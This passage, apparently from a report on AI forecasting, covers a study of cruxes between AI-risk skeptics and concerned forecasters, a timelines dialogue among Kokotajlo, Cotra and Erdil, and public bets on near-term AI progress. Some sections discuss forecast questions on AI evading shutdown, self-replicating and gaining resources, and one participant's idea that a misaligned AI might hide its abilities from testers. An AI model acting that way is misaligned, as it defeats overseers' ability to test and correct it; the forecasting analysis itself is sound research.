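| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI pursuing instrumental subgoals | 65% | 14% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
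| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |
| World growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |

Two people with opposite views of the danger could easily have made the same forecast about AI's progress in coding and mathematics. Learning the answers would also have changed their views little. The skeptics' median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% whether or not AI learned to write bug-free code, while the concerned group's was 25% if it did and 16% if it didn't.

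Forecasts of other capabilities differed more. The concerned group gave the robot four times the probability that the skeptics did, and the self-deployed AI programmer five times. Those questions were mildly convergent, but they too had less than half a percent of the maximum VOI for the median person in either group.

The groups also disagreed sharply about whether researchers would demonstrate AI pursuing instrumental subgoals. These are aims, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that would help an AI achieve almost any other goal. Many arguments for AI risk rely on the idea that capable systems will tend to adopt them. A demonstration would favour the concerned group's forecast by 65:14, or 2.2 bits, but the median person on each side said it wouldn't change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. One concerned participant thought such behaviour was easy to demonstrate.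 A skeptic had already reviewed a paper claiming to have found it and expected more such papers.

#### The best convergent crux

The question that did most to narrow disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". It was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

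The median pair on this question was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

| | Chance of yes | Catastrophe now | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A yes would widen their gap from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The report gives an expected gap of 21.5 points, a reduction of 5.35%. That percentage was calculated on the logarithmic scale but seems to have been applied to the gap in points. Averaging the two gaps directly, using the combined 22% chance of a yes, gives 21.7 points.

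Even this small convergence depends on whose probabilities one uses. Yael's possible revisions cancel out when weighted by Yael's own 31.5% probability of a yes, as they must for any consistent forecaster, so Yael should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake gives a yes only a 15% chance, which makes the expected gap 20.9 points. Most of any convergence would probably come from Yael becoming less worried when nothing happened, with very little coming from Blake becoming more worried.

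Some skeptics would have changed their estimates much more than Blake after a yes. Gus would have gone from 0.5% to 5%, and Kim from 0.02% to 5%, but they put the chance of a yes at only 3.5% and 0.1%, respectively. The skeptics' VOI is low partly because they thought a yes was so unlikely. When the institute recalculated it using the concerned group's probability of a yes, the median skeptic's VOI was about 120 times as high.

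Concerned participants disagreed about whether a yes should raise or lower their estimates of AI risk. Five would have raised theirs by 5 to 20 percentage points, while Ume would have cut theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a misaligned system clever enough to pass the test would probably be clever enough to hide its abilities, so a system that openly showed them was probably safe.

#### Answers that would drive the groups apart

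For each group, the question due by 2030 with the highest value of information (VOI) was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The most informative change would have been among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, for concerned participants and among superforecasters for skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was mostly because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning participants trusted would probably mean there was new evidence that would persuade them too, rather than because they were deferring to these people.

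The same lack of trust made the alignment researchers' opinions the most divergent crux. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would have lowered that to 15% if the researchers became much less worried, or raised it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at one in a billion, would have kept that estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so they could expect the gap between their estimates to grow from 30 points to about 33.

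Economic growth above 15% in a single year would be a far larger event than any benchmark result, and many people would take it as a sign that AGI had arrived. The question of whether it would happen had the highest value of information (VOI) of any question for the concerned group. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Two concerned participants, Vincent and Stella, would have moved in opposite directions. Vincent would have raised the probability of catastrophe to 60%, because an AI useful enough to transform the economy is probably powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would have lowered it to 1%, because the question excluded output from AI that humans didn't control, so growth on that scale would show that humans could control very powerful systems.

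### Why the answers mattered so little

Rosenberg and colleagues offer several explanations. The simplest is that events over seven years can't settle what will happen in the following seventy, up to 2100.

The skeptics' low starting estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later going above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already averages out to 0.1%, even if the estimate falls to zero in every other case. The maximum possible VOI is about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1% and 0.24 for someone at 25%, which is about 70 times as high. This explains why the skeptics' absolute VOI was so small, but the shares in the table are already adjusted for it. The concerned group's estimates could change much more, yet its best question due by 2030 still had only 2.43% of the maximum VOI.

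Some questions were somewhat more informative for individual participants than the group medians suggest. For each participant's own best question, the median share of the maximum was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. For a concerned participant whose estimate is 25%, 5% of the maximum corresponds to a question with a 20% chance of a yes, where a yes would lower the estimate to about 6% and a no would raise it to about 30%. Such a question would be well worth asking, even though it would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

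Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. Asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine it fighting off governments, while someone who doesn't may imagine a harmless case that only technically counts. The two would then give different conditional forecasts even if they would react the same way to any particular event. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong announcement raised a similar problem with the best convergent crux. Evading deactivation could mean starting a new copy whenever one is switched off, or it could mean breaking into secure computing clusters, which is far harder.

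The conditional forecasts weren't very stable. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters, the second larger than the first. If the answer was yes, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour, which was lower than their estimate if the answer was no. Several concerned participants also lowered their actual forecasts because of government attention to AI, although the group had expected to learn little from most of the policy questions. People may therefore change their minds more than their conditional forecasts imply, or in response to different things.

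Each group had only 11 people, so much of the ranking is noise. The institute redrew its samples at random many times to see which results held up. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top, but the order of most questions in the skeptics' ranking was largely due to chance.

Participants considered one question at a time. They didn't say what they would think if evaluators found dangerous abilities and an AI also wrote and deployed its own successor. Such events are likely to occur together, and the study doesn't show how far several answers together could change someone's mind.

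### Conditional trees

The 2023 project may just have failed to find the best questions. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and invite readers to propose better ones. They also doubt that any single question could do much to reconcile people who disagree so strongly, because if one existed, those people would probably disagree less already.

In *Conditional Trees*, a related project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested another way to produce informative questions about AI risk. They asked experts to build conditional trees, which are simplified Bayesian networks (diagrams in which the probability of one event depends on whether others have happened). A tree might start with whether evaluators find that AI can replicate itself. It would then split into two branches, giving the probability of a major AI-caused accident if they do and if they don't. Each path would end with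 an estimate of long-run risk.

This format makes people state how one answer changes the meaning of the next, which the 2023 participants never had to do. It also favors questions that are informative only in combination. An accident might change estimates of long-run risk only slightly on its own, but a great deal if evaluators had already shown that the system could resist shutdown. However, a tree needs many more judgments, because each combination of answers needs its own estimate of the final risk. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations, and five have 32. The 2023 project borrowed some candidate cruxes from the experts who were building these trees, so the two searches were not completely independent.

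### Scoring the two groups' forecasts

The mathematics question resolves yes if AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, or any problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list that was still unsolved in 2023. AI counts as responsible if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it, and a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides whether they did.

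The skeptics gave a yes a 20% chance and the concerned group gave it 10%, so a yes would favour the skeptics' forecast by 2:1, or one bit. In 2023, the median concerned participant expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 20% after a yes and 23.75% after a no. The median skeptic expected to put it at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. If they kept to those forecasts, even the solution of one of the most famous problems in mathematics would bring the groups closer by at most a few percentage points.

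The coding question is harder to judge because it requires AI to reliably write bug-free code, and a long program that works can still contain bugs.

The best convergent crux is a question that resolves by the end of 2030. The concerned group's median forecast for a yes was 25%, and the skeptics' was 1%. A yes would therefore favour the concerned group's forecast by 25:1, or 4.6 bits. A no would favour the skeptics' forecast by only 0.99 to 0.75, or 0.4 bits. If the answer is no, the median concerned participant expected to put the probability of catastrophe at 22.78%.

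### Catastrophe and the date of AGI

The institute sorted participants by their estimates of risk, as it had in the tournament, so the VOI figures don't directly measure how informative an answer would be about timelines. A participant who thought AGI would be equally dangerous whenever it came could take a breakthrough in coding as strong evidence that AGI was near without changing their estimate of catastrophic risk.

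The groups expected AI to gain power at very different speeds. They were asked when they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, three of whom said never. The two groups' forecasts of the probability of growth above 15% by 2070 did not overlap, ranging from 15% to 75% among the concerned participants and from 0.1% to 11.2% among the skeptics.

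However, displacing humans is a much higher bar than AGI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The survey had no question about when in the century this would happen, so participants with similar answers could have very different timelines. The skeptics thought that even then some important tasks would need people, robots would lag, and society might decide not to use such AI widely. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

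The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. They gave 30% and 40% chances that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives very bad within that time. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over later centuries. Much of their disagreement about catastrophe by 2100 was therefore about timing, although not specifically about when AGI would arrive.

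The forecasts of near-term events are more useful than the VOI figures for comparing timelines. The two groups' median dates for losing control of the future were four centuries apart, but they gave almost the same probability to bug-free coding by 2030. Their forecasts for the robot differed by a factor of four, so a successful demonstration would be two bits of evidence for the concerned group's view. But both groups thought a demonstration unlikely, and its absence would be only a quarter of a bit of evidence for the skeptics' view.

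## Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil compare their timelines, 2023

The 2022 tournament and its follow-up grouped people by how dangerous they thought AI was, so they tested timelines only indirectly. In November 2023, three forecasters who disagreed about when AGI would arrive spent three hours trying to find out why. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Erdil at Epoch AI. Oliver Habryka, of the online forum LessWrong, moderated the written discussion, which appeared there as *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues.

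Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast the year in which AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people did entirely remotely in 2023, whether or not employers had actually handed the jobs over. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063. Erdil's distribution was very wide, with a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

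### What they expected to see first

In Erdil's median scenario, companies would keep increasing the computing power used for training for another 5 to 10 years, until they reached supply limits. AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and it would handle more complicated programming. In ten years, one AI company might earn $30 billion a year, and the AI industry would resemble the technology industry of 2023, valuable but not transformative. AI would still lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug some complex code and have poor intuitions about which research was promising.

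Cotra found both this world and Kokotajlo's plausible, giving 25% to Kokotajlo's median world or something faster and 15% to Erdil's or something slower. All three expected larger models that were much more useful to programmers. Kokotajlo and Cotra also had the same picture of the first AI to transform research. It would be excellent at machine-learning engineering because companies had trained it specifically for that, but much worse than people at learning anything unfamiliar. Cotra compared it to a grizzly bear, which has an instinct for catching salmon. Cotra and Erdil both doubted that AI would soon get much better at transferring its skills to new kinds of task.

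### From good coding to most remote work

They disagreed about how much work would remain once AI was good at coding and similar tasks. Kokotajlo thought GPT-4 was already a good programmer, and he could not see it taking ten years to get from there to an AI equivalent to a remote OpenAI engineer who thought ten times as fast. He expected such AIs to speed up research even if humans still chose the experiments, and the faster research to fix the remaining weaknesses.

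Cotra thought the gap could well be that large. Since 2020, she had repeatedly expected impressive laboratory results to become economically valuable sooner than they did. Kokotajlo agreed that products had come late, but attributed the delay to the time it takes to fix problems and find customers. He thought AI companies could start using their own AI engineers long before the rest of the economy did. Only Cotra's explanation made the delay a reason to expect AGI later.

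Erdil's disagreement was more general. Kokotajlo and Cotra mostly relied on models in which AGI arrives once there is enough computing power to train it, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Erdil said that anyone who fully trusted such a model should roughly agree with Cotra, but gave a 50% chance that it captured most of what mattered. Erdil put the other 50% on its missing something important, even if nobody could say what. Progress from larger AI systems would do little to reduce that doubt, because Erdil expected AI to keep improving with scale even if scale alone could never produce AGI.

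They also argued about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would correct for this by multiplying a forecast, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people are too optimistic when they imagine a series of steps, but that this is no reason to halve the slope of a trend such as Moore's law. When Kokotajlo asked why the engineering left after 2030 should take 30 years and not 3 or 300, Erdil replied that the median was essentially an intuition about which betting odds to accept.

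Cotra pointed out that it is hard to argue over whether Kokotajlo's scenario has a 25% or a 50% chance, because the difference is "literally one bit of evidence" that one person sees and the other doesn't. Measured in odds, the difference is slightly larger, about 1.6 bits, or a factor of three. That is still smaller than the ratio between experts' and superforecasters' probabilities for the Olympiad result.

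### What would have changed their minds

Cotra and Erdil both named transfer as something that would change their forecasts. Suppose a company trained an AI on platform and adventure games, and it then became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would probably shorten his timelines substantially. It would also have moved Cotra towards Kokotajlo's timeline. Kokotajlo didn't consider it a crux because he expected AI to automate research without such an ability.

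Kokotajlo then sketched a deliberately fast scenario and asked how each stage would change the probability of AGI by 2027.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 can also operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Mid-2024: its developer trains it as a general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
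| 3. Early 2025: a larger model plays some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers are said to be twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all the research work at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four stages would have raised the odds of AGI by 2027 by 3.2 bits for Kokotajlo, 3.6 for Cotra and 2.7 for Erdil. Because these shifts are so similar, nearly two years of extremely fast progress would not have brought Kokotajlo and Erdil closer together, and the gap between their probabilities would have grown from 44 percentage points to 60.

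Only stage 5 would close the gap between the two, with a jump of 5.5 bits for Erdil. But Erdil had taken it to mean that AI could do nearly all the work of running an AI company, in which case AGI had almost certainly arrived. If AI had automated only the research and development, Erdil might have updated slightly or not at all.

Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a better test over dinner, which Kokotajlo described in the comments on *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments, and the test is when AI assistants could replace the engineers needed to carry out most of them. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and reported that Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. The result bears directly on the remaining work they disagreed about. Kokotajlo's four years end in late 2027. AI's success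 on very large, easy-to-check programming tasks in 2026 favours his side, though experiments are often harder to check.

### Their expectations against events

Erdil had suggested that AI could win Olympiad gold within five years in a world where AGI was still decades away. AI won it in less than two. Neither Kokotajlo nor Cotra had given a date for the medal in the dialogue. The result did not favour any of the three on when AGI would arrive.

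Revenue growth was evidence for Kokotajlo's and Cotra's timelines over Erdil's. Erdil had imagined one company earning $30 billion a year by about 2033. According to figures that Ajeya Cotra used, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning at that rate in December 2025. In early 2025, Erdil had already cited fast revenue growth when shortening the 40-year median to 30 years, but thought a larger cut wasn't warranted because AI's agency and coherence over long tasks were improving at about the expected rate.

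Progress by AI agents supported Kokotajlo's view more than Cotra's. After the dialogue, Cotra funded tests of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and expected AI to need two to three years to master them. By January 2025, 12 to 18 months looked more likely. But Kokotajlo had also expected slower progress on such tasks in 2024 than AI made, so the result is weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's view than Cotra's surprise suggests.

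Useful personal assistants came later than Cotra expected. Cotra had thought people would be able to buy an agent that booked flights and ordered groceries before AI could do hour-long programming tasks. Consumer agents became popular only in 2026, when more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Meta's Muse in a month and a half, as CNA reported that October. Cotra took the absence of such agents in 2024 as some evidence for longer timelines, which slightly favoured Erdil. If they had arrived on time, with benchmarks advancing as fast as they did, Cotra's timeline would have matched Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo had expected useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence, and so saw little evidence either way in the delay.

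AI still hadn't demonstrated transfer by January 2026, when Cotra judged that it couldn't yet play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training or extra help. This also favoured none of the three, because Cotra and Erdil had both expected to wait for transfer and Kokotajlo thought it unnecessary.

In the table's starting probabilities, Erdil gives a 94% chance that 2027 ends without AGI, and Kokotajlo gives 50%. That outcome would therefore favour Erdil's forecast by 0.9 bits, while AGI arriving by then would favour Kokotajlo's by about 3 bits.

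### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

By April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) objects that people who extrapolate AI progress to AGI rarely say which trend they are extrapolating, since no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work. Erdil extrapolated revenue instead. By a rough estimate, work that people could do remotely pays about $20 trillion a year worldwide. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially.

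However, Nvidia's growth since early 2023 had been closer to linear, adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil thought that too pessimistic, but industries that grow this fast usually slow down, so he chose a path in between. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

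Erdil also estimated that AI would at first probably need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2024, while all human brains together perform perhaps 10²⁵. If chips kept getting cheaper at the current rate, $10 trillion of annual spending would buy ten times the human total in 20 years. Both calculations could hold even if AI progress met expectations in 2026 and 2027.

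The main counterargument is that AI could automate its own research and improve its software very quickly without many more chips. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that this would speed up software progress tenfold during the next decade, because he expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold it back. He conceded that the arguments against such a speedup were "not very strong".

Nvidia's growth has since sped up. Its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Annualised revenue grew by nearly $60 billion per quarter over that year, three times the old linear pace and close to Erdil's exponential path. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but only modest evidence against a 20-year median, because one more doubling is compatible with Erdil's statement that it would be surprising if the AI industry's revenue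 kept doubling every year for eight years.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra also tried forecasting one year at a time. The forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark and much too low on revenue. In January 2026, Cotra published median forecasts for the end of that year, including a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The top score was then 154. By November it was 174, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Cotra expected METR's longest time horizon to rise from just under five hours to 24 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative". The revenue forecast, for December, is an annualised $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined.

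Cotra's forecasts for benchmarks and software engineering were too low, but that doesn't show whether Kokotajlo or Erdil would have done better, because neither had given probabilities for the same questions. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If it can't by then, the result will favour someone who had been certain of that over Cotra by only 0.15 bits.

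### How far the gap closed

None of the three changed their median during the dialogue. By January 2025, Cotra's timeline had shortened to a little over seven years, judging by a comparison with a colleague whose view was about midway between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's original views. Cotra changed it mainly after observing faster progress in agents, but was also deferring to engineers at METR and Redwood Research who used AI more. Erdil's move from 40 years to 30 also followed observations, mainly of revenue. The case for 20 years relied more on calculations and historical comparisons.

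Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 in January 2025, because agents had improved faster than expected while new large models had arrived more slowly. By April, the gap between Kokotajlo's date and Erdil's had halved, from about 36 years to 18. The ratio of their expected waits for AGI had barely changed, with Erdil's about eight times as long as Kokotajlo's, compared with ten times in 2023. Kokotajlo's forecasts later moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a median of mid-2028 for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

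In 2026, Kokotajlo returned to the six-stage scenario and judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months late. Others thought it was between stages 3 and 4. Someone pointed out that, by their own 2023 answers, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil should now have given AGI a 90%, 75% and 30% chance, respectively, of arriving within about two and a half years, and that all three seemed to be lower. Erdil agreed that 30% was too high and thought stage 4 must have sounded more impressive in 2023 than what actually happened. Progress had been faster than Erdil's median expectation, at around the 75th to 80th percentile, but moving from 6% to 30% would have required progress above the 90th.

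## Two public bets on near-term AI progress

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil compared probabilities without staking anything on them, but two earlier pairs of forecasters had put money or reputation behind theirs. In 2021 and 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a near-term event about which their views of AI led to different predictions, and settled on a mathematics contest. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against anyone who thought AGI was close. Christiano and Barnett lost their bets, but the two disagreements continued.

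### A dispute about takeoff

Christiano is an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagreed about *takeoff*, the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable. Christiano expected it to be gradual, with AI transforming the economy for some years before anything superintelligent exists. Yudkowsky thought a new idea in one laboratory might change everything before AI had much effect on the economy.

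They disagreed about how abruptly AI advances, not about when. Someone could expect an abrupt takeoff in 2060 or a gradual one that has already begun. Their bet therefore bears on timelines only because Christiano tied the result to a date.

In one of their written conversations in 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued over the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Yudkowsky saw it as something that just happened one day. He argued that historians can fit it into a larger story about transport, but nobody at the time could have used that story to predict it. Cotra, putting Christiano's case, answered that the first flight had little effect on the travel industry until after years of investment, and that transformative AI had already had its equivalent of that flight.

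### Why they found so few bets

Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Cotra suggested extending the trends for a basket of benchmarks, then counting how many broke upwards. Yudkowsky expected this to fail, because each of them thought his own view was the normal one that fitted the present world. Christiano would also claim any trend Yudkowsky pointed to, and both would end up consulting the same graphs and superforecasters. Straight lines were a sensible forecast for the next few years in either case, since Yudkowsky's story had business going on as usual until the world began to end sharply, and Christiano's had smooth growth continuing until it ended the world smoothly.

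By his own account, Yudkowsky's view implied few distinctive predictions before the end. Christiano accepted that this was possible, but fairly concluded that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky could not later cite those years as evidence for his view. Christiano wanted forecasts on the record because he was tired of hearing that reality kept surprising people like him. In another conversation, they discussed an AI that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky said that, if true, this falsified Christiano's view of modern AI, but nobody can score a judgment like that without a probability stated beforehand.

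Yudkowsky named events that would suggest Christiano was right, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. But Christiano's view didn't require them soon, so their absence would not count against him. Christiano, in turn, said he would be surprised if a single clever innovation, found with little work, helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky expected more innovations of that size. They could not agree on what counted as little work or which measurements were well enough established. Christiano predicted that no widely tracked metric would jump, that Yudkowsky would point to some new application, and that he himself would reply that it wasn't worth much.

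### Olympiad gold at 8% and 16%

The one disagreement that remained arose almost by accident, when Yudkowsky remarked that he wouldn't be surprised if AI made shocking progress on proving theorems in 2023 and won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. Christiano put the probability of that at about 1%. Another participant noted that the forecasting site Metaculus gave roughly 8% for a gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky said "at least 16%". Christiano first said less than 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after looking through past IMO papers and noticing how often four correct answers out of six had been enough for gold.

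Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gave the final terms in February 2022. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. They bet no money, only what Christiano called epistemic credit. A gold was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast, so he would gain one bit if it happened. Failure was 1.10 times as probable on Christiano's forecast (92% against 84%), so he would gain 0.13 bits if no AI won gold. It would take nearly eight failures to cancel one success. Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits if his forecast was right, and Christiano about 0.04 if his was.

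Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability if he wanted more credit for a win. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of gold, a win would have provided only 12.5:1 evidence in his favor, or 3.6 bits.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to about 50%. The first change doubles the odds, which is one bit of evidence, and the second is 1.2 bits. Given his 8% chance of gold overall, the first change implies that he gave gold a 12.8% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and a 6.4% chance if it wasn't. No gold by 2025 would have lowered his 25% only to about 24%.

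A shift from 25% to 40% is substantial, and few of the near-term results in the earlier cases moved anyone's timeline as far.

Christiano was more cautious about what could be inferred from a gold medal about the theories behind the two forecasts. He thought it would mostly test his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His claim that progress is continuous applied to crowded, well-funded fields, and theorem proving had attracted little investment. When a reader objected that a 2:1 shift towards Yudkowsky was far too large for a question neither man had studied much, Christiano largely agreed. A 2:1 shift is one bit of evidence about two forecasts that each took a few hours of thought, and only a fraction of that evidence bears on the worldviews behind them.

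### July 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-level scores in July 2025. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered and that the Olympiad certified its result. OpenAI ran its model on the same problems and had three former medallists mark the proofs. Each system solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the cut-off for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), traders on prediction markets had thought a gold that year unlikely.

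Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Before the contest, he had written in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he thought part of his error was "not really about AI forecasting", because he had raised his probability severalfold within a week of first stating it, without seeing any progress in AI. He had overestimated how hard problems were in a field he knew, and Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he most disagreed with. But Christiano also said that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

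Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that quick success at the Olympiad would be a sign that the world was as he expected, and that huge increases in economic output would be a sign that it was as Christiano expected. He called these two signs a "pretty bare portfolio".

The 2025 result was also narrow. If the cut-off had been one point higher, the same two systems would have missed gold, and Christiano would have been on course to gain his eighth of a bit. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about AI's progress, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats the medal as less important than the fact that general-purpose language models won it without tools. Christiano had thought a gold would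 most likely come from a more traditional theorem prover in a year with convenient problems. The bet's terms treated both kinds of system alike, although a gold from a theorem prover would have been much weaker evidence of general ability.

The strength of the evidence also depended on the bet's wording. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's terms required an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would have given the looser version about 10%, in which case a gold medal would have been 0.7 bits of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor.

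### The Riemann hypothesis

Christiano and Yudkowsky had also discussed a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, but made no bet on it. Yudkowsky suggested that such a proof would look more like his world than Christiano's if it came before AI had greatly accelerated economic growth. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky might be above 90%. Yudkowsky in fact put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end came within five years and 65% if it took longer. He was confident that there would be no rapid growth, but thought that people might never get around to this particular problem.

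In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end, so the word "automated" could be disputed. World growth is still far below 7%. On the probabilities Yudkowsky and Christiano gave in 2021, the proof favours Yudkowsky by between 1.2:1 and 1.95:1, or about a quarter of a bit to just under one bit. The comparison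 is rough because they were not quite forecasting the same event. If Yudkowsky's probability had really been 90%, the proof would have been worth 1.4 bits. Christiano had also said that a proof before rapid growth wouldn't surprise him much, since he expected 7% growth to come fairly late and was unsure where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI might do.

### The 2022 offer to people with short timelines

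The second bet was about timelines from the start. A LessWrong post had claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in which they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one. Takers could choose a deadline of 1 January 2026 at even odds, or 1 January 2030 at 3:1 odds in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour.

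The right-hand column gives Barnett's own later criticism of each milestone. APPS is a collection of programming problems.

| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | The trend already pointed above 90% within a few years |
| One training run that costs $1 billion at cloud prices or uses 10³⁰ operations | Likely if training runs kept doubling in size every six months |
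| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Olympiad gold, on Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably at near-human speed | Probably still a good bet |
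| Tesla's self-driving makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | The technology was already good, and most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 version, with each side staking $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version and staked $1,500 to win $500, which made sense only if he was at least 75% sure that AI would reach two or more milestones.

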